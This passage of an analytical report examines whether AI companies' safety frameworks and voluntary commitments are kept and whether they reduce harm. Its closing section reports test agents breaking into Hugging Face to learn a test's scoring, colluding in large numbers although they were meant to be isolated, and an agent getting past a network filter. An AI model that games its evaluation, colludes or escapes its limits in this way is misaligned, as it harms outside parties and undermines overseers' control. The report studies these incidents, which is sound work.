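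Google DeepMind had said it would update its safety cases through further testing and changes to its threat models. In version 3.0 of its framework, it said it might do so if monitoring made this necessary. It also allowed itself to justify a release partly by how little risk the model added compared with competitors' models.

Zhu found the same tendency in a larger sample. He traced 306 material changes to existing commitments, across twelve revisions by seven companies. Three-quarters of the changes weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it out of the binding text. He counted a change that both strengthened and weakened a commitment as a weakening, but excluding those changes lowers the share only to 70%. In their own accounts, the companies did not clearly identify 70% of the weakened commitments, compared with 52% of the strengthened ones.

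These counts do not show whether the frameworks became weaker overall. About three-quarters of the 306 changes weakened them, but the 306 exclude 173 new commitments. If those count as improvements, about 250 changes made the frameworks stronger and 230 made them weaker. Both totals also treat every change as equally important, although losing one promise to stop development could outweigh gaining a dozen promises to publish reports.

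### Whether companies keep their promises

There is much less evidence on the second claim. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes outside assessments of compliance as limited, partly because most frameworks are recent, companies publish little, and there are no standardised external audits. Outsiders can see some breaches, such as xAI's release of Grok 4 without a model card after it had committed to share evaluation results, but they would have no similar way to tell if a developer skipped an internal test.

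The best quantitative evidence concerns an earlier set of promises, the eight voluntary commitments that 15 AI companies made to the White House in 2023 on subjects such as testing, security and public reporting. Apple joined them in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scores all 16 companies on each. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed on 76% of them, and the whole team discussed the rest. They used only what the companies had published by the end of 2024, and gave a zero wherever they found too little evidence.

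The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which they would want to do anyway to attract customers. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had visible arrangements for sharing non-public information with the government.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the files a thief would need to run a model. Wang and colleagues report the average score as both 17% and 22.9%, but only 17% can be right. Eleven companies scored zero and the other five met at most two of the three indicators, so the average could not have been higher than 21%.

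Companies had mostly not promised to publish evidence, and they have good reasons to keep some security measures secret, so the overall average doesn't prove that they broke about half their promises. Other features of the scoring make the average too high. Several companies got full marks for watermarking audio and images because they don't make models that produce either. Meta got credit for protecting children because it works with child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

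The study also can't show that the commitments changed anything. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74% and the other ten companies 41%, but the members may already have been doing more testing and publishing more about it. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they did to meet each commitment, for example after six months, and whether they would have done it anyway.

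An outsider with access to internal files could resolve many of the zeros. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that third parties use "deep, secure access to non-public information" to assess a developer against relevant standards and verify its claims about safety and security. Such an auditor could check a company's protection of its model weights without publishing details that would help a thief. On the second claim, companies visibly keep some of their promises, but until such audits are common, outsiders won't know whether they keep many of the others.

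### Whether harm falls

NIST published the AI RMF without evaluating whether it works. *Effectiveness of the AI RMF* (2023), a one-page chapter of version 1.0, leaves evaluation to "future NIST activities" and encourages users to check periodically whether the framework has improved their own risk management. It lists nine benefits that users should expect, all of which concern how an organisation works rather than a reduction in harm. Examples are explicit processes for go/no-go decisions, a better organisational culture and more capacity for testing.

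NIST's roadmap for the framework lists measuring effectiveness among its ten top priorities, along with guidance on developing reasonable risk tolerances. NIST adds that its involvement will depend partly on its resources.

In January 2026, NIST published a contractor's report, *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development* (Lane, 2026), on how one might evaluate whether AI standards achieve their goals. Lane writes that very little earlier work has examined this for standards of any kind, and that the literature on emerging technologies such as AI is "even more scarce or nonexistent". One reason she gives is that people often treat publishing a standard as the goal. Her report is about standards from bodies such as ISO, but the method would suit the AI RMF equally well.

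Lane's first step is to write down a theory of change, an account of how the standard should lead from inputs and activities to outputs, outcomes and goals. For the retail chain with the CV-screening tool, the inputs would be staff time and money, the activity would be testing for bias, and the output would be a test report. The outcome would be a smaller gap between equally suitable groups of applicants, and the goal would be fairer hiring. Most of the evidence on AI frameworks stops at outputs, because documents are easy to collect.

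The evaluator then needs a counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened without the standard. The obvious approach is to compare firms that adopted it with firms that didn't. But adoption is voluntary, so the adopters may have been more careful to begin with. Lane therefore suggests that it is often better to compare how much each group changed. With invented figures for the average gap between groups of applicants, the comparison might look like this:

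| Firms | Gap before | Gap after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopted the standard | 10 points | 6 points | −4 |
| Did not adopt it | 12 points | 9 points | −3 |

The gap fell by four points at the firms that adopted the standard and by three at the other firms, perhaps because vendors had improved their tools. The best estimate of the standard's effect is therefore an improvement of one point. Comparing the two groups only after adoption would overstate the effect as three points. The one-point estimate assumes that both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, so it would be wrong if the adopters had also hired better recruiters that year.

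Lane writes that nobody has yet applied this approach to AI standards, or to standards in general, although it is well established in fields such as development economics. NIST is seeking public comments on her report and plans an online event about it, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Report Urges Measurable Outcomes for AI Standards*. Lane told the publication that asking for standards will produce many of them, but that this "doesn't mean they'll be adopted".

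An evaluation of this kind seems feasible for hiring tools, because thousands of firms use them and their results can be measured. It would be nearly useless for testing whether frontier safety frameworks prevent disasters. Suppose twelve developers each create a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster every year, and a framework would halve that chance. Over ten years, the chance of seeing no disaster is about 89% without the framework and 94% with it, so a decade without a disaster would be very weak evidence that the framework had worked.

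Stelling and colleagues scored frontier framework documents, Wang and colleagues looked for published evidence of action, and Zhu compared versions of policies, but none of them measured harm. To learn about the frameworks' effects, researchers will probably have to rely on more frequent events, such as failed safeguards and smaller accidents.

### The Hugging Face incident

One such accident happened while OpenAI had a threshold policy in force. From 11 to 13 July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI test of hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, and then moved to contain them.

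METR investigated and reported on 26 August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. It concluded that the attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to learn how the test's scoring worked.

The harm arose during testing, so the Preparedness Framework's conditions for releasing a model classified as High could not have prevented it. The policy also requires security controls while OpenAI develops such a model, but these mostly protect the weights from theft. It requires broader safeguards during development only for Critical models, and OpenAI had not yet classified any model as Critical. The policy also did not track loss of control, which appeared only in the newer Frontier Governance Framework.

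So the policy covered the ability involved, but only partly covered the stage at which the harm happened. Any threshold that takes effect after a test has this weakness. The developer tests a model to find out whether it is dangerous enough to need strong safeguards, and if it is, the test may be the first dangerous thing the developer does with it. A developer could reduce this problem by treating each new model as over the threshold until tests show otherwise, and isolating the tests accordingly.

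OpenAI responded with a two-week pause in reinforcement learning aimed at deployment, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Together with the pause in some internal work on Astra, these measures put more of the protection at the stage where the accident had happened.

They did not prevent another escape. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got past a network filter and sent queries to an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run and announced a pause in training its most capable models.

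One company's accidents can't show whether threshold policies reduce harm on average, because nobody knows what OpenAI would have done without such a policy. It might have tested less and had no accident in July, or it might have released the same agents to customers without learning what they could do.
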